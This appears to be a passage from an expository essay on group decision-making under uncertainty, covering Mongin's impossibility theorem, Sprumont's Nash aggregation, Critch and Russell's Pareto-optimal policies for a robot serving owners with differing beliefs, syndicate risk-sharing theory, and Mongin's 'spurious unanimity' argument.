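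The impossibility returns only for some sets of states. If the agents' utilities are affinely independent in each state of a set, one agent's probabilities must determine how likely the group considers those states relative to each other. In Mongin's example, two people are on holiday. In good weather, the adventurous one prefers rock climbing to canoeing and is indifferent between a picnic and a swim, while the quiet one cares only about the choice between a picnic and a swim. In bad weather, neither has any preference among the four. Affine independence therefore holds only in good weather, and the theorem constrains the group only there. A matching result applies to values. If every agent's tastes, and the group's, stay the same across a set of states such as "excellent weather" and "fair weather", and the agents' probabilities for those states are independent, one agent's utilities determine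 the group's in those states.

Outside such sets, a real compromise is still possible, even with unique probabilities. In one of Mongin's examples, each of three agents rules out a different one of three states and assigns probability one half to each of the other two. Their utilities are dependent in every state. He finds positive weights under which the group assigns each state a probability of one third, which is the average of the agents' beliefs but matches none of them. Mongin concludes that state-dependent utility neither fully restores the original paradox nor reliably avoids it.

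### Which of Savage's axioms is to blame

Of Savage's seven axioms, P1 requires a complete ranking without cycles, and P2 is the sure-thing principle. P3 is state-independence, stated for events instead of single states. Under P4, if the group would rather stake a better prize on one event than on another, it must do so whatever the prizes are. We need P3 to speak of the group's tastes and P4 to speak of which events it considers likelier. The other three axioms are more technical.

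Mongin remarked that the sure-thing principle was the natural assumption to question, though he chose not to weaken it. Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, argued instead that P3 and P4 are each incompatible with strong Pareto.

The reason is that whenever Ruth prefers an outcome $x$ to an outcome $y$ and Sam prefers $y$ to $x$, both prefer the contract "$x$ with the canal, $y$ without" to its reverse, because each expects to get the outcome they prefer. Suppose the group is indifferent between $x$ and $y$. By P3, it does not matter to the group which of the two it gets in which state, so it is also indifferent between the contract and its reverse. That violates weak Pareto. The group can therefore never be indifferent between two outcomes that the owners rank in opposite ways. If its ranking of lotteries has no sudden jumps, it can avoid such indifference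 only by always following the same owner's preference when the two disagree, and strong Pareto does not allow that.

P4 also forces the group to side with the same owner in every dispute. Suppose the group sides with Ruth about one pair of outcomes and with Sam about another. For the first pair, both owners want Ruth's favourite to come with the canal, so the group must stake the outcome it prefers on the canal. For the second pair, both want Sam's favourite to come without the canal, so the group must stake the outcome it prefers on "no canal". P4 does not allow both.

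Neither argument uses the sure-thing principle (P2), so a group that gives up only P2 still faces the impossibility. A group that gives up P3 and P4 can keep P2 and respect unanimity. Chambers and Hayashi show that if such a group has a state-dependent expected utility and satisfies Pareto indifference, it must rank acts by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities.

### Adding expected utilities

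Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, divides the responses to Mongin's theorem into two camps. The "Savage approach" keeps expected utility for the group and relaxes unanimity, while the "Pareto approach" keeps unanimity and relaxes expected utility for the group. One reason to take the Pareto approach is that a probability in Savage's theory is only a system of weights on events, and may reflect more than an estimate of likelihood. Savage and Aumann discussed a man whose wife is gravely ill. He may think it very likely that she will die and yet give that event a low weight, because he would not enjoy anything without her. If two agents' weights differ for reasons like this, neither need be mistaken, and the planner has less justification for overruling what both want.

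The table of equal weights shows a problem with the weighted sum, the simplest rule of the Pareto approach. The group values keeping the field at 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 and selling it at 1.1, so it keeps the field, as both owners wish. Yet when it compares outcomes, it ranks a sale above both the orchard (1.0) and the pasture (1.0). It therefore turns down a certain sale for an act that is bound to yield an outcome it ranks lower, which would seem confused in a single person. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, describe the general problem as a conflict between dominance across agents and dominance across states. Here, every agent prefers keeping the field, but selling it yields the outcome the group ranks higher in every state.

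The group's choice looks odd only if we treat the sum as one person's preference. Ruth expects an orchard and Sam expects pasture, and no one in the group thinks that keeping the field is likely to yield an outcome worse than a sale. The group's two outright comparisons average over both owners, each of whom has something to lose.

The formula still leaves the weights open, and Sprumont objects that without a way to set them there is no rule. Relative utilitarianism sets them by putting every agent's utilities on a scale from 0 for the worst relevant outcome to 1 for the best, then adding the expected utilities with equal weights. The table already uses this scale, so its figures also apply to relative utilitarianism, and P3 fails for this rule too.

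It also fails P4, as two bets show. The group ranks a sale above both the orchard and the pasture. When the prizes are sale and orchard, it prefers the sale without the canal (0.8 + 0.47 = 1.27) to the sale with it (0.63 + 0.2 = 0.83), as if it thought the canal unlikely. When the prizes are sale and pasture, it prefers the sale with the canal (0.63 + 0.7 = 1.33) to the sale without it (0.3 + 0.47 = 0.77), as if it thought the canal likely. Both owners agree with both choices, but no single group belief about the canal would explain them.

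Relative utilitarianism obeys the sure-thing principle. Four conditions together single out relative utilitarianism and close variants of it that weight the agents according to their beliefs: the sure-thing principle, the Pareto principle, a continuity condition, and the requirement that adding an outcome must not change the ranking of two acts if everyone's best and worst outcomes stay the same.

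Outcomes that do shift someone's best or worst can change the verdict. In Sprumont's medical example, one person has disease A and another has disease B. Each disease may have no treatment, a good one or an excellent one, with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the person who has it. A good treatment for A alone then ties with a good treatment for B alone. If an excellent treatment for B turns out to be impossible, a good one becomes the second person's best possible outcome and its utility rises to 1. The planner must now favour treating B, even though the two available policies have not changed. Sprumont sees no moral error in this, but he points out that planners often cannot tell how good the best possible outcome would be.

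The opposite camp can use the same normalization. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) characterizes the rule that adds the normalized utilities and separately averages the probabilities. A group that follows this rule satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and it sells Ruth and Sam's field.

### Multiplying expected utilities

Sprumont's own proposal needs only the worst outcome for each agent. It sets that outcome's utility to 0 and ranks acts by the product

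$$U_1(f)^{\gamma_1} \times U_2(f)^{\gamma_2} \times \dots \times U_n(f)^{\gamma_n},$$

where $U_i(f)$ is agent $i$'s expected utility for the act and the exponents $\gamma_i$ are weights that sum to 1. The weights may depend on the agents' beliefs but not on their utilities. The rule takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, who used a product of utilities in his theory of bargaining. No agent's unit of utility matters, because doubling all of Ruth's numbers multiplies every act's score by the same factor.

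Sprumont proved that these are the only rules that satisfy three conditions: weak Pareto together with Pareto indifference, continuity, and "independence of harmless expansions". The last condition says that adding an outcome does not change the ranking of two acts if every agent finds that outcome at least as good as that agent's original worst. In the medical example, the two policies stay tied after the discovery that an excellent treatment for B is impossible.

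The policies tie because each leaves one person with the worst outcome and so scores zero. A policy that treats nobody also scores zero. The product rule satisfies weak Pareto here but not strong Pareto, which would require the planner to prefer treating one person to treating none.

With equal weights, the exponents do not affect the order, so we can leave them out. Keeping the field then scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and selling it scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so this group also keeps it. The group's preferences form a complete ranking without cycles, but they can violate the sure-thing principle as well as P3 and P4.

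A coin toss is enough to show the first of these failures. If heads brings an orchard and tails brings pasture, Ruth and Sam each have an expected utility of 0.5, and the product is 0.25. Pasture either way scores 0, because it is Ruth's worst outcome, so the group prefers the first act. The two acts differ only on heads, so by the sure-thing principle the preference should survive if we replace the pasture on tails with an orchard in both. But the first act then gives an orchard for certain, which scores 0, while the second gives pasture on heads and an orchard on tails, which scores 0.25, so the group's preference reverses.

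Sprumont defends the reversal as fair. The group liked the first gamble because it gave each owner a chance at a favourite outcome, and after the replacement the other act does this instead. Savage's axioms place no conditions on a person's reasons for a preference, but a group's preference summarizes many people's preferences, and the reason behind one comparison may not apply to the next. Sprumont therefore proposes a weaker version of the principle, which his rules satisfy: we may replace the shared part of two acts only with something that every agent finds equally good. The defence is convincing for a planner who cares about giving everyone a chance, but it doesn't help an insurer who only wants good estimates from a panel.

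A weakened form of P4 also holds. Suppose a flood that ruins the field is the worst outcome for both owners. The group can then bet consistently with the flood as the bad prize and any other outcome as the good one. It regards one event as likelier than another if the product of the owners' probabilities is higher. The canal gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and "no canal" gets 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the group prefers to bet on the canal. These products rank all events, but in general no probability would produce the same ranking. Without the flood, Ruth's worst outcome is the pasture and Sam's is the orchard. No outcome is worst for both, so under Sprumont's definition the group has no opinion about which event is likelier.

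Adding an outcome that one person considers the worst can still reverse the rule's ranking of two other options. A sale scores 0.30. A lottery that gives an orchard with probability 0.25 and pasture otherwise is worth 0.25 to Ruth and 0.75 to Sam, so it scores about 0.19 and the group sells. Then somebody adds a quarry to the agenda. Ruth finds it as far below pasture as pasture is below an orchard, while Sam places it between the orchard and the pasture. Ruth's zero point moves down to the quarry and all her other utilities rise by 1. The sale now scores 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 and the lottery 1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94, so the group prefers the lottery, although nobody has proposed choosing the quarry. Changing the formula would not fix this, because Sprumont shows that no continuous rule satisfying his Pareto condition can rank two acts independently of every other outcome on the agenda. He compares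 this result to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting.

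## How Pareto-optimal joint policies settle bets

A group that adds its members' expected utilities can respect every preference they share, but its tastes will then vary with the state. Ruth and Sam had to decide about their field before they knew whether the canal would come. If a group can instead observe something before it acts, the same rule commits its members to bets against each other, even if none of them meant to gamble. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this with a robot that divides a cake.

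Alice and Bob jointly own a robot that will look at a cake and then give all of it to Alice, all of it to Bob, or half to each. Each owner gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole cake, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Before the robot sees the cake, they have to choose its policy, a rule that specifies what it will do after anything it might observe.

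If the robot always splits the cake, each owner gets a utility of 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this policy and prefers it to the split.

The policy is a bet on the colour, with the cake as the stake. Neither owner would give up an even split to toss a fair coin for the whole cake, which would be worth only 15 to each. They accept the bet on colour because each thinks they are very likely to win. One of them must be badly wrong, so some economists deny that such bets deserve endorsement. But the ex ante Pareto principle rules out the even split, because both owners prefer the bet.

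### Why fixed weights fail

Harsanyi's theorem suggests giving the robot a fixed weight $r$ for Alice and $1-r$ for Bob, and having it maximize the weighted sum of their utilities once it has seen the cake. The colour affects nobody's utility, so whatever the robot sees, giving everything to Alice scores $30r$, splitting scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. The robot gives Bob the cake if $r$ is below 1/3, gives it to Alice if $r$ is above 2/3, and splits it in between. The robot has no reason to look at the colour, so it cannot settle a bet on the colour.

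Ties are the only loophole. At $r = 1/3$ the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, and it could let the colour decide between those two. But neither option gives Alice more than half a cake, so the policy is worth at most 20 to her, and the bet was worth 27. At $r = 2/3$ Bob is in the same position. Critch and Russell conclude that every fixed weighting is worse in advance than the bet for at least one owner. An even-handed one, which splits the cake, is worse for both. (A lopsided weighting need not be wasteful. At $r = 0.9$ Alice always gets the cake, and nothing can improve on that for Bob without costing her something.)

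The bet does maximize a weighted sum if the weights depend on the colour. When the cake is red, Alice's utility has weight 0.9 and Bob's has weight 0.1, the probabilities they gave to red. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 3. When the cake is green, the weights swap, so giving Bob everything scores 27 and giving Alice everything scores 3. These weights are the factors $a_1p_1(s)$ and $a_2p_2(s)$ from the two-agent impossibility proof, with $a_1 = a_2$.

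If Alice and Bob start with unequal weights, $w$ for Alice and $1-w$ for Bob, the robot compares $0.9w$ with $0.1(1-w)$ when it sees red and $0.1w$ with $0.9(1-w)$ when it sees green. It gives the whole cake to an owner whose resulting weight is more than twice the other's, and otherwise splits it.

| Initial weight on Alice | Red cake | Green cake | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
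| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The full bet is the right policy for any initial weight from about 0.18 to 0.82. The row beneath it shows how little an agent may have to give up to benefit another when their beliefs differ. Letting Bob have half of a green cake lowers Alice's expected utility by only 1 unit compared with always getting the cake, but raises Bob's by 18 because he is confident that the cake will be green.

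### The general rule

A machine that serves several agents will usually observe and act many times. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived a rule for this general case, which Critch and Russell restate. Call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one agent without being worse for another. Let $h$ be the history at some moment, made up of the observations $o$ and the machine's own actions $a$ up to then. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are initial weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that, after every history, the machine's next action $x$ maximizes

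$$w_1\,P_1(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,E_1[U_1 \mid h, x] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,E_2[U_2 \mid h, x].$$

$P_1(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$ is the probability Alice would have given at the outset to the observations $o$ if the machine were to take the actions $a$. Her priority weight at that moment is this probability multiplied by her initial weight. The last factor is her expected utility, under her own beliefs after the same observations, if the machine takes action $x$ and then continues with the policy. The rule extends to any number of agents, with one such term for each.

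The machine therefore uses an agent's beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that agent. It also checks those beliefs against what it has observed to decide how much weight the agent gets. Only the estimate mattered for Ruth and Sam, because they had nothing to observe before they chose. With equal weights, the rule then reduces to the sum of their expected utilities, so they keep the field.

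Only predictions about what the robot observes can change the priority weights. Suppose Alice and Bob also disagree about whether the cake contains nutmeg, which the robot cannot taste. This disagreement does not change their weights, no matter how wrong one of them is. If Alice dislikes nutmeg, the robot still uses her own probability that the cake contains it when estimating how much she would enjoy a slice.

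### The proof

Before the machine observes anything, it can toss a coin to choose between two policies and follow the chosen one from then on. We can plot every policy by its value to Alice and its value to Bob, as we did with Ruth and Sam's acts. A coin toss between two policies gives a point on the line between theirs. If the machine has finitely many possible observations, actions and time steps, the attainable points therefore fill a convex polygon, a shape without dents. For the cake, the upper right edge of the polygon runs through the five pairs of values in the table.

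A Pareto-optimal policy must lie on that edge. Because the polygon has no dents, we can lay a ruler against it at any point of the edge without cutting into the shape. The slope of the ruler gives two weights for which no attainable point has a higher value of

$$w_1V_1 + w_2V_2,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the policy's values to Alice and Bob. Conversely, a policy that maximizes such a sum leaves no room to make both agents better off.

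If Bob's weight is zero and Alice is certain that the cake will be red, the robot may throw a green cake away, because Alice expects to lose nothing by this. Such a policy satisfies the definition of Pareto optimality in Critch's paper, which requires only that no other policy be strictly better for both agents. Critch and Russell use a stricter definition that excludes this kind of waste, and the theorem holds under it only if both weights are positive.

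We can restate the two agents' problem as a problem for one. We scale the weights so that they sum to 1, and imagine a coin, hidden from the machine, that lands on "Alice" with probability $w_1$ and on "Bob" with probability $w_2$. The world then works as the named agent believes, and the machine's score is that agent's utility. The expected score of a policy is $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$, the sum we have just maximized. So a Pareto-optimal machine acts like a single Bayesian who is unsure whose model of the world is true, and who wants to maximize the utility of whichever agent has the true one.

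Bayes' rule supplies the rest. After the observations $o$, the probability that the coin landed on "Alice" is

$$\frac{w_1P_1(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))}{w_1P_1(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) + w_2P_2(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))}.$$

The machine's past actions are no evidence about the coin, because it would have chosen them the same way however the coin landed. A single Bayesian's best plan takes the best available action after each history that could occur, given how the plan continues. The value of an action is therefore Alice's conditional expected utility times the probability of "Alice" given the history, plus Bob's times the probability of "Bob" given the history. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every action, so we can drop it, which leaves the formula in the theorem.

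The hidden coin is a strange fiction because it ties a question of fact to a question of value. If the cake is red, the machine assigns a higher probability both to Alice being right about the world and to her utility being the one to pursue. Critch calls this a mixture of "is" and "ought", and suggests that people might recognize it from their own experience. Someone who acted on a blend of several outlooks, and shifted between them as evidence came in, might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world. Alice and Bob need not interpret the policy this way. Alice's accurate prediction gives her no moral claim to the cake beyond what they both agreed to in advance, and neither utility function changes.

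Harsanyi's result is the special case in which the agents share their beliefs. They then give the same probability to every series of observations, so that factor cancels and the initial weights apply throughout. Suppose Alice and Bob are both 90% sure the cake is red. Giving it to her if it is red and to him if it is green would now be worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. With equal weights, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour.

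### How fast priority moves

To see how the weights move over time, suppose the robot divides a new cake every day and each owner's utilities add up over the days. Alice and Bob start with equal priority weights and disagree less than before. Alice thinks each cake has a 0.6 chance of being red, independently of the others, and Bob thinks 0.4. They would not bet on one cake alone, because a 0.6 chance of winning it is worth 18 and half a cake is worth 20. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5.

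| Cakes so far | Alice's probability for the series | Bob's probability for the series | Alice's priority relative to Bob's | Division of the latest cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1.50 | Half each |
| Red, red | 0.360 | 0.160 | 2.25 | All to Alice |
| Red, red, green | 0.144 | 0.096 | 1.50 | Half each |
| Red, red, green, red | 0.086 | 0.038 | 2.25 | All to Alice |
| Red, red, green, red, red | 0.052 | 0.015 | 3.38 | All to Alice |

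The bet was unattractive for one cake but is worthwhile for the second. Alice gives two reds a probability of 0.36, two greens 0.16 and one of each 0.48. The second cake is therefore worth 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4 to her in advance, slightly more than a guaranteed half. Bob's figure is the same.

The stakes grow over time. If 60 of the first 100 cakes are red, Alice's priority weight is $1.5^{20}$ times Bob's, or more than 3,000 times. Bob then gets no cake until green cakes have outnumbered red ones by 19 from that point on. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each red cake multiplies the ratio by 9, so if the first three are red, Alice's weight is already 729 times Bob's.

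Bob loses this much because he keeps making the same bad prediction. Suppose instead that both owners learn from the cakes. After $r$ red and $g$ green ones, Alice gives the next cake a probability of $(r+2)/(r+g+3)$ of being red, and Bob gives it $(r+1)/(r+g+3)$. They start at 2/3 and 1/3 and gradually come to agree. Multiplying out their predictions shows that the ratio of Alice's priority to Bob's is always

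$$\frac{r+1}{g+1}.$$

After 60 red and 40 green cakes, the ratio is 61/41, or about 1.5, and the robot still splits the cake. An agent that starts with a poor guess but learns as fast as the others loses some priority early on and then keeps the rest.

An agent who gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all priority. If Bob had been certain of green and the first cake came out red, his priority weight would fall to zero and stay there, because every later weight contains that zero as a factor. Bob would have seen no loss in this beforehand, because he considered red impossible. If a blue cake arrived that both owners had considered impossible, both weights would be zero, every action would maximize the sum, and the robot could throw the cake away without violating the theorem. Owners who want sensible behaviour in such a case must give at least a small probability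 to everything that the robot might see.

### Older results on sharing risk

Economists studied the same problem in insurance long before anyone applied it to robots. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, Borch (1962) found that when insurers trade risks and each takes the market price as given, the result is not generally Pareto-optimal, so they have to negotiate. When they agree on the probabilities, a Pareto-optimal division of money maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. In every state, an extra dollar must then have the same weighted value for each insurer, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to another would raise the sum.

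Robert Wilson, in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), allowed the probabilities to differ. A syndicate in his sense is a group that makes a joint decision under uncertainty and shares the payoff. The condition for an efficient division is now that

$$w_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i'(c_i(s))$$

is the same for every member $i$ in each state $s$, where $c_i(s)$ is the member's share of the money and $u_i'$ is the extra utility from one more dollar. The first two factors are the priority weight again. If Alice and Bob divide $100 instead of a cake, have equal initial weights, and each have a utility equal to the logarithm of their money, the condition gives Alice $90 if the colour is red and $10 if it is green. Their shares match their priority weights exactly.

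Wilson also asked when a syndicate's choices could be described by a single group utility and a single group probability, so that they would satisfy Savage's axioms. With logarithmic utilities they can. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose between investments whose total payoff depends on the colour. If the cake is red, a total of $z$ dollars has a group value of

$$\left(\tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1\right)\ln z,$$

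plus a constant that does not depend on $z$. The bracket is 0.5, and it is 0.5 for green as well. The two of them therefore choose among investments as one person would who had logarithmic utility and averaged their beliefs. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the group probability explains only how they rank totals. It does not explain how they divide each total, and the division still favours Alice when the colour is red and Bob when it is green.

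The sharing rule in this example is linear because each owner's share in a given state is a fixed fraction of the total. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result on this point. When beliefs differ, linear sharing guarantees a group utility and a group probability, but is not in general necessary for them.

Many groups have no such representation. In *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Gollier (2003) finds that the probability a group appears to assign to a state usually depends on the group's wealth in that state, which amounts to a state-dependent utility. He also finds that members who tolerate more risk have more influence on the group's apparent beliefs, because they take a larger share of each bet. A member fully insured by the others has no stake in the outcome, so that member's opinion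 about it should not count.

Critch and Russell do not cite this literature, but the central condition of their theorem and its application to sequential decisions both appeared earlier. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, from the 1960s, solves a special case in which a syndicate pays out money over time, and gives explicit formulas for compounding the members' probabilities. Critch and Russell add a rule for any machine that observes and acts in a finite number of steps, and they interpret the weights as a Bayesian's uncertainty. The zero-probability problem seems to have received less attention in the older work. According to *Bilateral Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Exposure Constraints*, Wilson and some later authors assume that the agents agree about which events are impossible.

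Agents might also bet for reasons other than conflicting beliefs. The cake example has no "aggregate uncertainty", since there is one cake to divide whatever its colour. In such cases, the classical prediction is that risk-averse agents who share their probabilities fully insure each other and do not bet. Boonen, Ghossoub and colleagues (2026) examine whether this prediction holds when one agent has rank-dependent utility, meaning that the agent distorts probabilities according to how good or bad the outcomes are. The bets in Critch's theorem come from disagreement alone, because all of its agents maximize expected utility.

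### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell tested a simple example in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). They adapted FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which a simulated robot crosses a grid one square at a time. One agent wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 chance of taking the robot to an unintended neighbouring square. The robot observes its position but is not told which agent is right about the ice. Desai and colleagues computed an approximately optimal policy for the mixture problem and ran it both with and without slippery ice.

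On the lake without slips, the robot first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The agent who believed the ice was slippery gave eight successful moves a probability of $0.8^8$, or about 0.17. The other agent, who wanted goal 1, gave them a probability of 1, so its relative priority grew by a factor of about six. On the slippery lake, the robot happened to slip on its first move. The agent who had ruled out slips immediately lost all priority, and the robot went to goal 2.

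They also estimated how the losing agent would have judged its prospects along the way. From each point on the robot's path, they ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey on the kind of lake that agent believed in. The agent who wanted goal 2 expected a good result until the robot turned, and then its expected reward fell sharply. For the agent who wanted goal 1, the expected reward vanished at the first slip.

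The experiment's result was almost inevitable, since a correct solution to the mixture problem has to behave this way. The experiment is more useful for illustrating timing, since a losing agent may notice nothing until the robot changes course. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), referees asked for larger tests in which the robot could not see everything relevant about its surroundings. One also pointed out that the method is not really reinforcement learning, because the robot calculates its policy from models supplied in advance and does not learn from rewards.

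Another referee doubted that people would want a Pareto-optimal policy, because they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else. In the cake example, the equal bet treats both owners alike in advance, so this objection is stronger once the colour is known and one of them has nothing. The referee also doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. This is a serious practical difficulty, because small errors in a stated probability compound with every observation.

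### Disagreement that survives discussion

The theorem uses the probabilities the agents hold when they choose the policy. Critch and Russell assume that these probabilities are common knowledge, which means that Alice knows Bob's, Bob knows that she knows them, and so on. They also assume that neither agent wants to revise after learning what the other thinks. They call this assumption critical. In the cake example, suppose Bob is confident that the cake is green because he has seen the baker's order, while Alice is confident that it is red only because most cakes from this bakery are red. His eagerness to bet should then make her suspicious. If she learned his reason, she would agree with him and refuse the bet.

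In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that agents who start from the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they disagree about an event. So if rational agents openly acknowledge that they disagree, they must have started from different priors, not merely seen different evidence. Gollier similarly assumes that his agents "agree to disagree" because they see the world differently, and so learn nothing from one another's behaviour. Such disagreements may exist, for instance between two schools of economic forecasting that have read all the same data. But most disagreements between people about to sign a contract involve some private information.

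*Equilibrium Contracts for Syndicates with Differential Information* (Kobayashi, 1980) studies syndicates whose members have private information and must agree on both a decision and a way to share the proceeds. Critch suggests that agents might trade information for priority. Alice could accept a lower initial weight in return for Bob's information, which would help her choose a policy that serves her. He leaves open how such a trade should work and how to ensure that agents report their beliefs honestly.

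### Holding the loser to the bargain

The theorem does not determine the initial weights. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would never agree to it. An acceptable policy must be worth more to each agent than that agent's fallback, which is what the agent could get without a deal.

Even the right weights may not guarantee this. Suppose Alice will not join for less than 28. If her initial weight is exactly 9/11, the robot is indifferent between the full bet, worth 27 to each, and the policy worth 29 to her and 18 to Bob. It could choose between the two policies by tossing a fair coin at the start, which would be worth 28 to her and 22.5 to him. But the rule equally allows the full bet, which she would reject. Critch suggests a tiny adjustment to the agents' utilities that would curve the edge of the polygon, so that each choice of weights determines a single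 point.

A harder problem arises once the robot has seen the cake. If the cake is red, Bob knows that he will get nothing, and he no longer has any reason to support the policy. The robot has no reason to deviate from the policy. It keeps the initial weights and its record of observations, and by that standard giving the cake to Alice is still the best action. No other division would now be better for both owners. But if Bob can switch the robot off, Alice may have to offer him half the cake to stop him. If both foresee this, the bet is worth only 20 to each in advance, no more than the split they wanted to improve on.

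Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract succeeds only if the agents remain willing to uphold it "after its implicit bets have been settled." They hope nations that might otherwise race to build rival AI systems will prefer to share one, because each would expect to gain, given its own beliefs. But a nation that saw a powerful shared system give its interests less weight would have a much stronger motive to break the agreement than Bob has. It might also have the means, since the parties usually keep some control over the system once it is running. The theorem does not account for this control, which Critch and Russell list among the problems for future work.

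Agents who cannot enforce a full bet can still make a smaller one. Suppose that, once the colour is known, the robot splits the cake anyway with probability $q$. The winner then expects $30 - 10q$ and the loser $20q$, so in advance each owner values the policy at

$$0.9(30 - 10q) + 0.1(20q) = 27 - 7q.$$

With $q = 1/4$, the policy gives Alice and Bob each an expected utility of 25.25 before the colour is known and leaves the loser with an expected utility of 5 afterwards. If 5 is enough to keep the loser from switching off the robot, Alice and Bob keep three quarters of the expected gain that the full bet offers over an even split.

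## Unanimity for conflicting reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet on the cake's colour to an even split, but only because each expects to win. Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" and argued that a planner need not respect it. He made the argument in a 1997 paper that influenced other theorists for almost two decades before a journal published it.

His main example is a bridge. A small, poor country, L, has kept its old crafts and a simple kind of farming. Its neighbour, T, has grown rich quickly but damaged its traditions and environment in the process. An international organization will pay for a bridge between them as soon as the people of L agree. Some of them expect the bridge to bring in a flood of goods, people and techniques from T, and hope that this will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life. They think L is too small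 to interest T's businessmen, so they expect the bridge to make life a little more convenient and change nothing else. Everybody in L therefore wants the bridge. In Mongin's view, this agreement does not justify paying for it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Mongin requires a planner to have reasons for ranking one option above another, and he claims that the agents' preferences are not reasons in themselves. He also lets the planner draw only on those preferences and the agents' own reasons for them. So the planner's reasons can only come from the agents' reasons, and in L these conflict. One camp wants the bridge because it will change the country, and the other because it won't. To choose between these reasons, the planner would need a principle of arbitration, and the last premise doesn't supply one.

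The shared preference therefore does not bind the planner, although it does not count against the bridge either. The planner might still decide that one camp is right about T's businessmen and about the old way of life, and favour the bridge for that camp's reasons. The agreement between the camps would then play no part in the decision.

The claim that preferences are not reasons is the most contentious of the three, and Mongin defends it by asking where preferences could get their authority. Mere taste has little authority. Liking books better than gymnastics gives someone no claim on public money for libraries, even if everyone shares the taste. Welfare has more authority, but people can prefer what is bad for them, as many smokers do. Democratic decisions have authority too, but a decision is not a preference. Citizens could unanimously elect a president for tactical reasons, even though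 some of them thought the winner was the worst candidate. Mongin concludes that the Pareto principle is appealing because it resembles other principles.

The restriction on what the planner may use is a form of individualism. The planner adds no values or information of their own, which separates following the agents from overruling them for their own good. Mongin also assumes that the agents are fully rational. Nobody in L has reasoned badly, and each camp's case for the bridge would be sound if its beliefs and values were right.

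The impossibility theorem also gives a reason to doubt the ex ante Pareto principle, but only to people who already think that the group should maximize expected utility. Mongin's argument does not need that assumption, but it relies on philosophical premises that a defender of unanimity can reject, whereas the theorem relies on algebra.

### How common the problem is

Take an event $E$ and two outcomes, $c$ and $c'$. One act yields $c$ if $E$ happens and $c'$ if it does not, and a second act swaps the two. For agent $i$, the first act's expected utility exceeds the second's by

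$$[\,p_i(E) - p_i(\text{not } E)\,]\;[\,u_i(c) - u_i(c')\,].$$

Both factors are positive for an agent who thinks $E$ likelier than not and prefers $c$, and both are negative for an agent who thinks $E$ unlikely and prefers $c'$. The product is positive in each case, so the two agents prefer the same act even though they disagree about the probability of $E$ and about which outcome is better. This is why Ruth and Sam both preferred "orchard with the canal, pasture without". Ruth gave the canal a probability of 0.8 and had factors of 0.6 and 1, while Sam gave it 0.2 and had factors of −0.6 and −1.

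In Savage's framework, the method behind Ruth and Sam's bet on the canal and a die roll yields such a pair of acts whenever two agents have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose both think an event $A$ more likely than not, but the first agent gives it a higher probability. Savage's events are so finely divisible that, for any fraction $t$, some part of $A$ is exactly $t$ times as likely as $A$ in the eyes of both. If we choose $t$ between

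$$\frac{1}{2p_1(A)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{2p_2(A)},$$

that part has a probability above one half for the first agent and below one half for the second. With Ruth's 0.8 and Sam's 0.7, any fraction from about 0.63 to 0.71 will do, and the die gave 2/3. (If both agents think $A$ unlikely, the same construction works on "not $A$".) Since every fraction in the range gives another event, the agents have infinitely many spurious agreements, however close their beliefs are.

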